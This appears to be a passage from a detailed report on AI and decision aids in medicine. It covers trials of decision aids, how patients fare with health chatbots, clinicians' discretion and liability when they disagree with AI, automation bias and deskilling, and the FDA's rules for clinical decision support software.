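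The module makes no prediction for exercise or any other non-surgical treatment. A patient who sees an 80% chance of improving with surgery and no figure for exercise may compare 80% with zero, although in the earlier invented example half of fit patients improved without an operation. The three questions about preferences also use a scale from "surgical management" to "non-surgical management", so someone who wants lasting relief has to express that wish as a leaning toward one of the treatments. Jayakumar and colleagues hope that later versions will also predict the results of non-surgical treatment.

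Patients' choices alone do not show whether a tool has informed or steered them. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports a 28-patient trial of a chatbot about testing for inherited cancer risk. In the chatbot group, 11 of 15 patients had the genetic test, compared with one of 13 in the other group. The chatbot may have helped patients get a test they already wanted, or it may have persuaded them to have it. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to know what each patient cared about and whether the choice matched it.

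### What 209 trials of decision aids found

Some trials have measured this. In *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) reviewed 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The trials compared patient decision aids with usual care for 71 different decisions, and nine of the trials were on joint replacement.

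| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials (participants) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13) | 21 (9,377) | Moderate |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 (25,492) | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 (7,796) | High |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 (12,104) | High |
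| Being unclear about one's values | 7.9 points lower | 55 (11,880) | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 (4,348) | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 (3,707) | High |

If 40 in 100 patients made an informed choice that matched their values under usual care, about 70 in 100 would do so with a decision aid, based on the first row. This is the best available evidence for the third premise. However, only about one trial in ten measured this outcome, and Cochrane's public summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, gives that as the reason for only moderate confidence.

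The review tests only part of the argument. Usual care could mean general information, a guideline summary or nothing, so the results do not show how decision aids compare with a good recommendation, or with one that uses the patient's own values. The search ended in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and many of the aids were pamphlets, videos or websites. In 161 of the trials, Stacey and colleagues could not tell whether participants or staff knew who had the aid. They call for more research on whether patients keep to the treatment they chose and on what the aids cost.

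The review also counts a fall in clinician-controlled decisions as a benefit. The fall does benefit patients who had left the decision to a doctor because they did not know they could take part, but it may be a loss for patients who wanted the doctor to decide. The pooled figure does not separate the two groups.

Consultations were only 1.5 minutes longer when clinicians used a decision aid during the appointment. When patients used the aid beforehand, consultation length did not differ significantly, although only five small trials measured this.

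### Two trials with arthritis patients

Two recent trials tested decision aids on a choice like the one in the knee example, and their main results differ sharply. Jayakumar and colleagues tested Joint Insights at a university clinic in Austin, Texas, between 2021 and 2022. Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026) tested a printed booklet at two Danish hospitals, reported in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*. Each pair of results below lists the figure for patients with the full decision aid first.

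| | Texas | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 201 with knee arthritis | 581 with hip or knee arthritis |
| Random assignment | By patient | By surgeon (20 surgeons) |
| Decision aid | Education, preference questions and personal predictions, before the consultation | Booklet with option cards and general statistics, during the consultation |
| Comparison group | The same education module alone | Usual consultation |
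| Main measure of decision quality | How fully the clinician discussed the choice, from 0 to 100 | Percentage of patients who were well informed and received the treatment they preferred |
| Main result | 84.4 and 71.4 | 43 and 44 |
| Received preferred treatment | 91% and 76% | 71% and 74% |
| Had surgery | 25% and 15% | 79% and 88% (within six months) |
| Length of consultation | 24.0 and 22.5 minutes | 29.4 and 25.5 minutes |

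The two main scores measure different things. The Texas score came from asking patients five questions, such as whether the clinician offered a choice, discussed the pros and cons of each treatment and asked what they preferred. It left out patients' knowledge, partly because the standard knowledge questions focus on surgery. The Danish measure required patients to score above 60% on a knowledge test and to receive the treatment they said they wanted.

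But the measures do not explain the whole gap, because Pedersen and colleagues also asked patients about the discussion. On that score, also from 0 to 100, the booklet group was ahead by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The lead in Texas was 13 points.

The patients and their usual care differed too. Danish patients typically see a general practitioner and a physiotherapist for a long time before going to a hospital, and many arrive wanting an operation. Surgeons there have about 30 minutes for a first consultation. In both Danish groups, 58% of patients were well informed, so the booklet does not seem to have added much to what patients learned in the usual consultation. Patients also had little time to think about the booklet, since they saw it only while talking to the surgeon.

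Surgeons and patients were not blinded to who had the decision aid in either trial, which could have strongly affected the Texas result. In Texas, the same two surgeons saw patients in both groups. Both were among the researchers, and one had helped develop Joint Insights. Jayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the surgeons may have engaged differently with patients who had the full tool, and the main score was the patients' own account of that conversation. The tool's two developers on the research team had no personal financial interest in it, but their university has a royalty agreement with the company that makes it.

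The largest Texas effect, on knee health, is also the hardest to explain. After six to nine months, patients with the full tool scored 69.5 out of 100 for knee health and the others 47.0, although the groups had started almost level. More operations cannot account for the gap, because even if surgery added 50 points, ten more operations per 100 patients would raise the average by only 5. The researchers suggest that patients who had the tool were more engaged and kept to their treatment plans. Such a large benefit from a report read before one appointment needs to be confirmed by a team that did not build the tool.

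The trial also does not show that the personal predictions caused the difference, since the same patients answered the preference questions too. Jayakumar and colleagues cite two trials in which another team gave knee patients an online decision aid and individual outcome predictions. In one, decision quality improved, mainly because patients knew more. In the other, patients' regret, satisfaction and quality of life were not clearly better than with usual care.

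Pedersen and colleagues call their result inconclusive rather than evidence of no effect. Their data are compatible with the booklet reducing the proportion of good decisions by 30% or raising it by 20%. If patients were unsure which treatment they preferred, the measure counted them as not having received their preferred treatment. These patients made up 15% of the booklet group, and some may have been content to let the surgeon choose.

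The booklet may have affected the choice itself. Surgeons scheduled surgery for 65% of patients in the booklet group and 87% of the others. But surgeons enrolled their own patients and knew which group they were in, and the knee patients in the booklet group rated their health better at the start (a median of 65 out of 100, compared with 50). Some of the difference in surgery may come from which patients surgeons enrolled. By six months, the difference had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant.

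The Texas clinic operated on more patients with the tool than without it, while the Danish hospitals operated on fewer. The Texas difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. A good decision aid could raise or lower surgery rates, depending on whether patients had been having fewer or more operations than they wanted. The surgery rate is therefore a poor measure of how much the decision was the patient's own.

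### Asking a chatbot directly

Patients who consult a chatbot on their own have complete formal control, because no clinician or hospital list filters their options. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* contrasts chatbots with web searches, which often return fragments that lay people struggle to judge. A chatbot combines the information into one response, adapts it to what the user has said and answers follow-up questions. Whether this gives patients effective control depends on how well they can use the chatbot.

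Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in late 2024. Participants read doctors' descriptions of everyday medical problems and imagined having the symptoms. They chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group used a search engine or a trusted website.

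| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the comparison group did significantly better than chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. The two groups chose the right level of care about equally often.

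Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, and users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right ones from the model's suggestions. This is a serious problem for the third premise, because these users saw several options but lacked the knowledge to tell which ones fitted their case. However, the premise is about patients applying their own values, whereas judging a diagnosis takes medical knowledge, so a chatbot may be more useful to someone who already has a diagnosis and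 is choosing between treatments.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

Models have improved greatly since 2024, but most newer tests leave out the human user. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 60 written cases, each with 16 variations, to ChatGPT Health, the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. Its advice on borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually toward less urgent care, if the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms.

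Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the 52% to four of the cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. They gave the original versions of these cases to six newer general-purpose models, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. Under the original instructions, which required a single letter as the answer and forbade questions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the same cases read like a patient's message and the models answered in their own words, they under-triaged 50% of the time. But every under-triaged free-text answer recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as care within 24 to 48 hours. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice also depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report back, which a single-message test cannot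 follow up.

The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often current chatbots would send home someone with an emergency, but they still make errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three under-triaged some cases and made major safety errors, especially in acute and high-risk situations.

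Tests of this kind cannot show whether patients now do better with a chatbot. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient, and the simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review covering 138 public-facing uses of chatbots, found that most studies of people looking for health information rated the chatbot's answers or asked users for their opinions, and few observed what people did.

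*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, involved people with real symptoms. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. In one version the user led the conversation, and in the other four the model asked questions before giving its list of possible diagnoses. The researchers compared these lists with the diagnoses that 1,228 participants said a clinician had given them. The lists were on average 27.6% more accurate when the model led the interview.

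In a smaller sample of 517 cases, the chatbot's lists were also significantly more accurate than those of physicians who read the same conversations. The physicians could not ask questions, so this does not show that the chatbot would outperform a doctor in a consultation. But the result suggests a remedy for one of the failures that Bean and colleagues found, because patients do not have to know which symptoms matter if the chatbot asks about them. The study did not measure whether people then picked the right diagnosis from the list or sought the right care, which was the other failure.

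In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on the results of Bean and Ramaswamy, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, advised patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now. This advice is reasonable for someone with chest pain who can reach a doctor. It is less clearly right for someone who would otherwise use a search engine, because participants in the study by Bean and colleagues chose the right level of care about equally often with a chatbot as with a search engine, and newer models are much stronger.

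### How patients see doctors, calculators and AI

Surveys show which kinds of support patients say they want. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,185 US adults in the summer of 2024. Each person considered six imagined decisions, such as whether to have a lung biopsy or a colonoscopy. The recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator or a doctor with AI.

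Participants trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. The odds of trusting the recommendation were 1.35 times as high for a doctor alone, and 0.59 times as high for a doctor with AI, as for a doctor with a risk calculator. But when participants chose which kind of doctor they would prefer, the doctor with a risk calculator came first in five of the six situations, with 46 to 54% of the choices. For depression, the doctor alone was narrowly ahead. The doctor with AI got 18 to 21% in every situation.

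The definitions in the survey probably contributed to this. Participants read that risk calculators can easily explain their predictions because they use simple math, and that AI cannot always explain its own. Their answers may reflect a wish for advice they can understand as much as a dislike of AI. PREDICT Breast would count as a risk calculator under these definitions. Joint Insights also gives patients a percentage, but it would count as AI because its model learned from the records of more than 700,000 patients.

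Rossi and colleagues also asked participants to write down their concerns. One wrote that risk calculators were useful, "but in the end, I want to decide". Few people wrote about control so directly, though more wanted the doctor and patient to decide together. Comments about being heard and involved were most common when people wrote about doctors (11%), then risk calculators (9%) and AI (6%). Participants were imagining these situations. Some may have been thinking of doctors who had not listened to them, but few would have had a doctor who openly used AI.

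## What is left to the clinician

Many of the people Rossi and colleagues surveyed wanted a doctor to share in the decision. How much freedom the doctor needs to do that depends on why doctors have discretion at all.

### What clinician autonomy is for

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay from the University of Tübingen, argues that patients and physicians have different kinds of autonomy. Patients may refuse treatment for a bad reason or no reason, because the choice concerns their own lives. Physicians have no such right, but they have discretion because general rules cannot cover every patient's circumstances and someone has to fit the care to the person. The essay calls this "purposeful autonomy" and distinguishes it from freedom of conscience, such as refusing to perform an abortion, which AI does not affect.

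On this view, clinicians should give up discretion wherever something else serves patients better. Suppose trials showed that software chose blood thinners after knee replacement better than surgeons did, with fewer clots and bleeds. A surgeon could not then refuse to consult it just because they preferred to work alone. But a surgeon who had reason to think the advice was wrong for a particular patient could still depart from it, and might have a duty to.

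The essay argues that physicians still need discretion because current tools are limited, and that they can exercise it only under three conditions.

1. They have enough information about the tool and its output. A surgeon who sees a 90% chance of improvement should know whether the figure comes only from patients whom other surgeons had already picked for the operation.
2. They have the skill to combine the output with everything else they know, and to discuss it with the patient.
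3. They are free to deviate in justified cases.

Together these come close to what effective control requires. The essay's case for discretion also depends on the factual claim that patients do better when physicians can overrule the software. If that became false, the same reasoning would support restricting physicians.

### Whether the decision is the clinician's own

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, values human judgment for a different reason. Zeiser separates three questions about responsibility. Accountability concerns who deserves blame if things go wrong, answerability concerns who can justify the decision, and attributability concerns whose decision it was, meaning whose values it expresses.

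Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants. She cannot see how it weighs experience against education, or how it treats diversity. If she follows its ranking, she makes the final choice, but the priorities behind it are not hers. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, which occurs when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence the outcome and that the person deciding has not endorsed. The gap remains even if Susan's priorities happen to match the software's, because she has to know the software's priorities to make them her own.

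In medicine, it therefore matters whether a clinician and a system disagree about facts or about values. Suppose software estimates that a fit knee patient has a 90% chance of improving with surgery, and the surgeon, who has examined the leg, expects 70%. Follow-up of enough similar patients could show whose estimate is closer, and a surgeon who adopts the better one keeps the same priorities. Now suppose their probabilities match, but the software counts a serious complication as equal to four missed improvements and the surgeon thinks it is as bad as ten. In the earlier example, the software would recommend surgery and the surgeon would not. No follow-up data could settle this disagreement, and a surgeon who defers to the software is applying someone else's weights.

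Zeiser suggests three ways to close the gap. The tool can show its value judgments so that users can endorse or reject them, let users change them, or leave them out and supply only information. Zeiser warns that the third is harder than it looks, because descriptive information can also undermine attributability. For instance, a survival calculator that omits side effects makes no recommendation but still directs attention to survival.

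The argument has a weakness when applied to clinicians. The surgeon in Rapid City who removed whole breasts without offering the smaller operation made decisions that were entirely the surgeon's own. But in a preference-sensitive decision the weights should come from the patient, so there is no special reason for the clinician's values to shape the result. The clinician should make the medical judgments about which options are reasonable for this patient and whether the estimates fit. The clinician should also be able to explain the choice to the patient, which is what Zeiser means by answerability.

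The two views disagree about cases where software gives better care than clinicians do and its values happen to suit the patient. On the Tübingen view, nothing important is lost when the clinician defers, while on Zeiser's the decision is less the clinician's own even though the patient does well. But it would be hard to justify asking patients to accept worse care so that their doctors can own their decisions. In medicine, the attributability gap is more useful as a reason to expose hidden weights than to protect clinicians' discretion for its own sake.

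### Do clinicians judge better than the software?

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, presented in *Science* and in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), directly challenges the claim that patients need a physician's judgment. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test used to evaluate it. That version turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The diagnostician starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when the diagnostician asks for it, and makes up consistent results for tests the file does not mention. Another model grades the final answer.

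MAI-DxO is a language model that simulates a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the likeliest diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests that would add little. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The same model without the panel focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests.

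Park Jeong-min (2026), reporting for the Korean outlet iNews24, gives the results from the *Science* version.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Hard journal cases, physicians without reference materials | 83% | 22% |
| Hard journal cases, physicians with textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% |
| Cases from US emergency admissions | 80% | 47% |

The physicians were generalists, and specialists or teams would normally handle the hardest cases, so the 36% figure understates what a good hospital can do. This matters less for the emergency cases, where the gap was still 33 points. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a narrower lead in a separate study, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. We can no longer assume that generalist physicians do better than software at working out a diagnosis from findings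 that someone else has recorded.

The simulation leaves out much of the work that comes before and after that task. Nobody examines a patient. The findings are text that a clinician wrote after feeling the abdomen or hearing the murmur, so the diagnostician never has to notice something that nobody recorded. Every patient in the journal cases had a real disease, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find disease in healthy people. They counted the cost of tests in dollars but not the pain, risk or waiting for patients. The simulation also ends at the diagnosis. The diagnostician can ask whether the patient has traveled, but the score does not depend on learning whether the patient would accept surgery or what they hope to be able to do afterwards. Microsoft has since begun a study of real patients with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

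The omissions show what clinicians might add, but they do not prove that clinicians add it. Physicians can improve on the software's results without being more accurate than it is, but they have to overrule it in the right cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software is right in 80 of 100 cases and the physician overrules it in 15. If the physician corrects 10 of its errors and spoils 5 of its right answers, 85 cases end up right. If the physician corrects 5 and spoils 10, 75 end up right, and patients would have done better with the software alone. MAI-DxO's scores cannot show which result real physicians would get, because the study compared physicians with the software instead of letting them overrule it.

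### The legal risk of disagreeing

Even a physician who would be right to overrule the software may hesitate if doing so could lead to a lost lawsuit. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), published by Axios on November 23, draws on an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over a brain bleed that a radiologist had missed and the other over a missed lung abnormality in a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the facts, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether the jurors learned its error rate.

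| Brain-bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often it misses bleeds | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. Jurors who learned the AI's error rate were more lenient toward the clinician. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right.

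Error rates matter because most flags can be false even when the software is good. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software flags nine of them along with 50 scans without one. Of its 59 flags, 50 (85%) are false. Jurors who knew that would more easily see why a careful radiologist might reject a flag.

In every version, the radiologist had missed a real abnormality. A radiologist who correctly rejects one of the 50 false alarms is unlikely to end up in court over it, so radiologists face a legal penalty only for disagreements that turn out badly. The legally safest course is then to order another scan for every flag. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which costs money and makes patients anxious.

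Lawsuits over treatment may work differently from lawsuits over a missed finding. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended a US experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). The new study added German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas lay juries decide in the United States. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after her doctor either followed or rejected an AI system's advice on chemotherapy dose. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

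| Dose given | AI's advice | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose (followed) | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard | Unusual dose (rejected) | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Unusual | Same dose (followed) | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual | Standard dose (rejected) | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

For the same dose, the doctor whose AI agreed always got the higher rating, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. AI support thus gave doctors some protection, which they lost by opposing the AI. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize that participants judged a doctor who accepted unusual advice about the same as one who rejected it, and conclude that liability need not stop doctors from following novel AI advice. A clinician who wants to deviate is in the worst position when rejecting conventional advice, which means going against both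 the software and normal practice.

The penalty was modest. Average ratings of doctors who gave the same dose differed by less than one point, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole thought even the least favored doctors reasonable. The researchers recruited people in 2023 and 2024 and excluded more than two in five, many of them for failing attention checks. Participants also read only a short summary, without the expert testimony and deliberation of a trial.

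Malpractice lawsuits centered on AI are still rare. In October 2025 the chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, a large US malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that there had been no documented US case. KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) reports that the insurer's chief executive had seen almost none by June 2026. But fear of a lawsuit can change behavior even without one. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than half named this fear as a source of stress.

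Changing how clinicians work can reduce the risk of liability. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study with mock jurors, and *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* puts their number at 282. Nearly 75% found that a radiologist who read the scan once and disagreed with the AI had failed in the duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, although the error was the same. Reading twice also has the clinical advantage of preserving an independent first judgment, but it takes time.

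Hospitals can add to the pressure by making a tool compulsory. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended, and for hospitals, insurers or vendors to bear responsibility if a product they require causes a harmful error. It also describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, in which the developer was not liable because its license left the final decision to doctors. Formally leaving the decision to clinicians can therefore shift the blame to them even if they could not have known that the software was wrong.

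### Following wrong advice

Clinicians also follow wrong advice when legal liability is not at stake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The group given the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large.

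Experience partly protects clinicians from wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms after seeing a suggested grade that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the right grade only 19.8% of the time, and even the most experienced did so only 45.5% of the time.

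Explanations have not solved the problem of clinicians being misled by a model's errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a study in which 457 hospital clinicians were asked to identify the cause of patients' breathing failure. They were right 73% of the time without help. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 points, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When clinicians also saw images showing what the biased model had relied on, the loss was 9.1 points, a difference that could be chance. On these figures, a hospital that could not tell whether its model was accurate or biased would lose accuracy on average if the chance of bias were above about one in five.

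All three studies used written cases or stored images and deliberately included far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. The results therefore show what happens when advice is wrong, not how often clinicians harm patients by trusting software. A physician is usually right to follow a system that is correct 95% of the time, but discretion depends on recognizing the other 5%. These clinicians often failed to do that, although nobody required them to accept the advice.

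### Losing the skill to check

Spotting errors takes skill, which may fade when software does the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centers still did some examinations without AI, and the researchers compared those from the three months after they adopted it with examinations from the three months before.

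The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One explanation is that they had become used to waiting for the software to point out growths.

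The study was observational, so other changes could have contributed to the drop. The two periods involved different patients, and the centers were doing more colonoscopies in the later one, which may have left doctors more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose an ability, so the drop may reflect a change of habit that would reverse once doctors knew they were working without AI. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then have all of them work unaided.

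Losing a skill need not harm patients if the software does the job better and is always available. The loss matters when the system fails, when a patient moves to a clinic that lacks it, and when someone has to judge whether its output is wrong. The last case is a problem for the Tübingen essay's argument, because physicians deserve discretion there only while they can use it well, and relying on the tool may weaken that ability. A hospital could then cite its clinicians' poor unaided performance as a reason to give them less freedom, even though its own software had helped cause the decline. Regular practice without the software would be one way to avoid this, though some of the patients examined that way would get worse examinations.

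### Overruling an answer and noticing a missing one

These pressures vary with the kind of support. A recommendation gives the clinician one answer, so disagreeing with it leaves a record. Alert systems log every override, and *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep a permanent record of AI findings on the images themselves. Such records expose the clinician to blame, but they also let others review whether the clinician or the software was right, as the expert reviewers did with the red alerts in Kenya.

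If a tool leaves a treatment off its list and the clinician doesn't think of it either, the omission goes unrecorded, because the clinician has agreed with everything on the screen. Omissions are a realistic concern with language models too. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models in a Harvard-led study were accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions a doctor should consider before reaching it.

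The mock-jury results suggest that a list would also change the legal incentives. If jurors are less severe when the software missed the same thing, a doctor who overlooks a diagnosis that was not on the list would seem no more careless than a doctor without software, while one who rejects a listed diagnosis would seem more careless. Clinicians would then have a reason to work through every item on the list and little reason to look beyond it. This is an inference, because the jurors in these experiments judged single findings and single recommendations rather than lists.

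| Support | How a clinician's disagreement shows | What experiments have measured | What rests mainly on argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation or flagged finding | As a recorded override | Clinicians often follow wrong advice; mock jurors blame those who reject right advice | That real courts will do the same |
| List of options | Only if the clinician adds or asks for something that is not on it | Members of the public rarely chose outside a list they were free to leave | That clinicians will overlook what a list omits, and that nobody will notice |
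| Outcome estimate | Rarely, since a clinician can discount a number without saying so | Clinicians who saw a risk estimate looked again at the patient, in small studies | That estimates can make a decision less the clinician's own |
| Ranking with built-in weights | As a choice further down the ranking | Models' weights can differ from those of physicians | That clinicians who follow the ranking give up their own judgment of what matters |

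The evidence is therefore strongest for recommendations, where disagreement is easiest to see, partly because researchers can count overrides. That does not mean recommendations threaten clinicians' control more than lists do. Researchers could test lists in the same way, by omitting the right diagnosis from the list in a random half of cases and counting how often clinicians supply it themselves. Mock jurors could then judge the clinicians who failed to supply it.

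## How the law treats lists of options and single recommendations

In the United States, whether software offers a list of options or a single recommendation can determine whether its developer needs permission to sell it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. The developer may then have to give the agency evidence that the software is safe and effective before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support from device regulation, and lawyers and developers have argued since about how much.

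### The four criteria

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, excludes software from the definition of a device if it meets all four of the section's criteria.

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
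2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

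The FDA explains how it reads these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind the agency or developers. The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. In the knee case, software that measures the joint on an X-ray fails the first criterion, while software that uses the radiologist's written report can pass. The number of options the software shows does not affect these two criteria. For example, the FDA classifies software that analyzes an abnormality in an image and lists possible diagnoses as a device. The evaluative AI application for skin cancer images would also be a device if a company sold it for clinical use, although it recommends nothing.

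The third criterion separates software that supports a professional's judgment from software that replaces or directs it. According to the FDA, lists of options, prioritized lists and lists of possible next steps all meet the criterion. Its examples include software that lists treatments in order of priority for the type of arthritis in a patient's record, so a knee tool that ranked surgery above exercise could meet it. Drug-interaction warnings also meet it, including the one about the painkiller and the blood thinner. An alarm for sepsis or stroke does not, because it gives a specific diagnosis to act on immediately.

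To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state which professionals and patients the software is for and what information it uses. They should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of testing. For each patient, the software should point out relevant gaps, such as a missing test result.

The FDA classifies two of its examples differently because of this criterion. Both are ranked lists of drugs, based on outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The cancer list passes because clinicians can see the reason for the order, read the full studies and find out which ones best match the patient. The depression list is a device because clinicians cannot do these things. To meet the criterion, a ranking like Watson for Oncology's would have to disclose that it ordered treatments by disease-free survival, which would address part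 of McDougall's objection to hidden values. But the criterion does not require software to let the patient change that priority.

The fourth criterion comes closest to effective control because it concerns whether a clinician has the information and time to disagree. However, it depends on how the developer intends the software to be used, and clinicians may use it differently. The software would remain exempt even if a surgeon with half a minute per patient never opened the studies. The FDA adds only that some developers may need to test whether users can in practice review the basis for a recommendation.

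Congress also let the health secretary bring an exempt type of software back under device rules after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. One factor the secretary considers is whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the software's advice.

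### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The September 2022 version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* interpreted the third criterion strictly. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment was a device, while software that gave a list could be exempt. The FDA cited automation bias, writing that users are more likely to accept an output without considering other information when it is a single output than when it is a list. The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a small correction.

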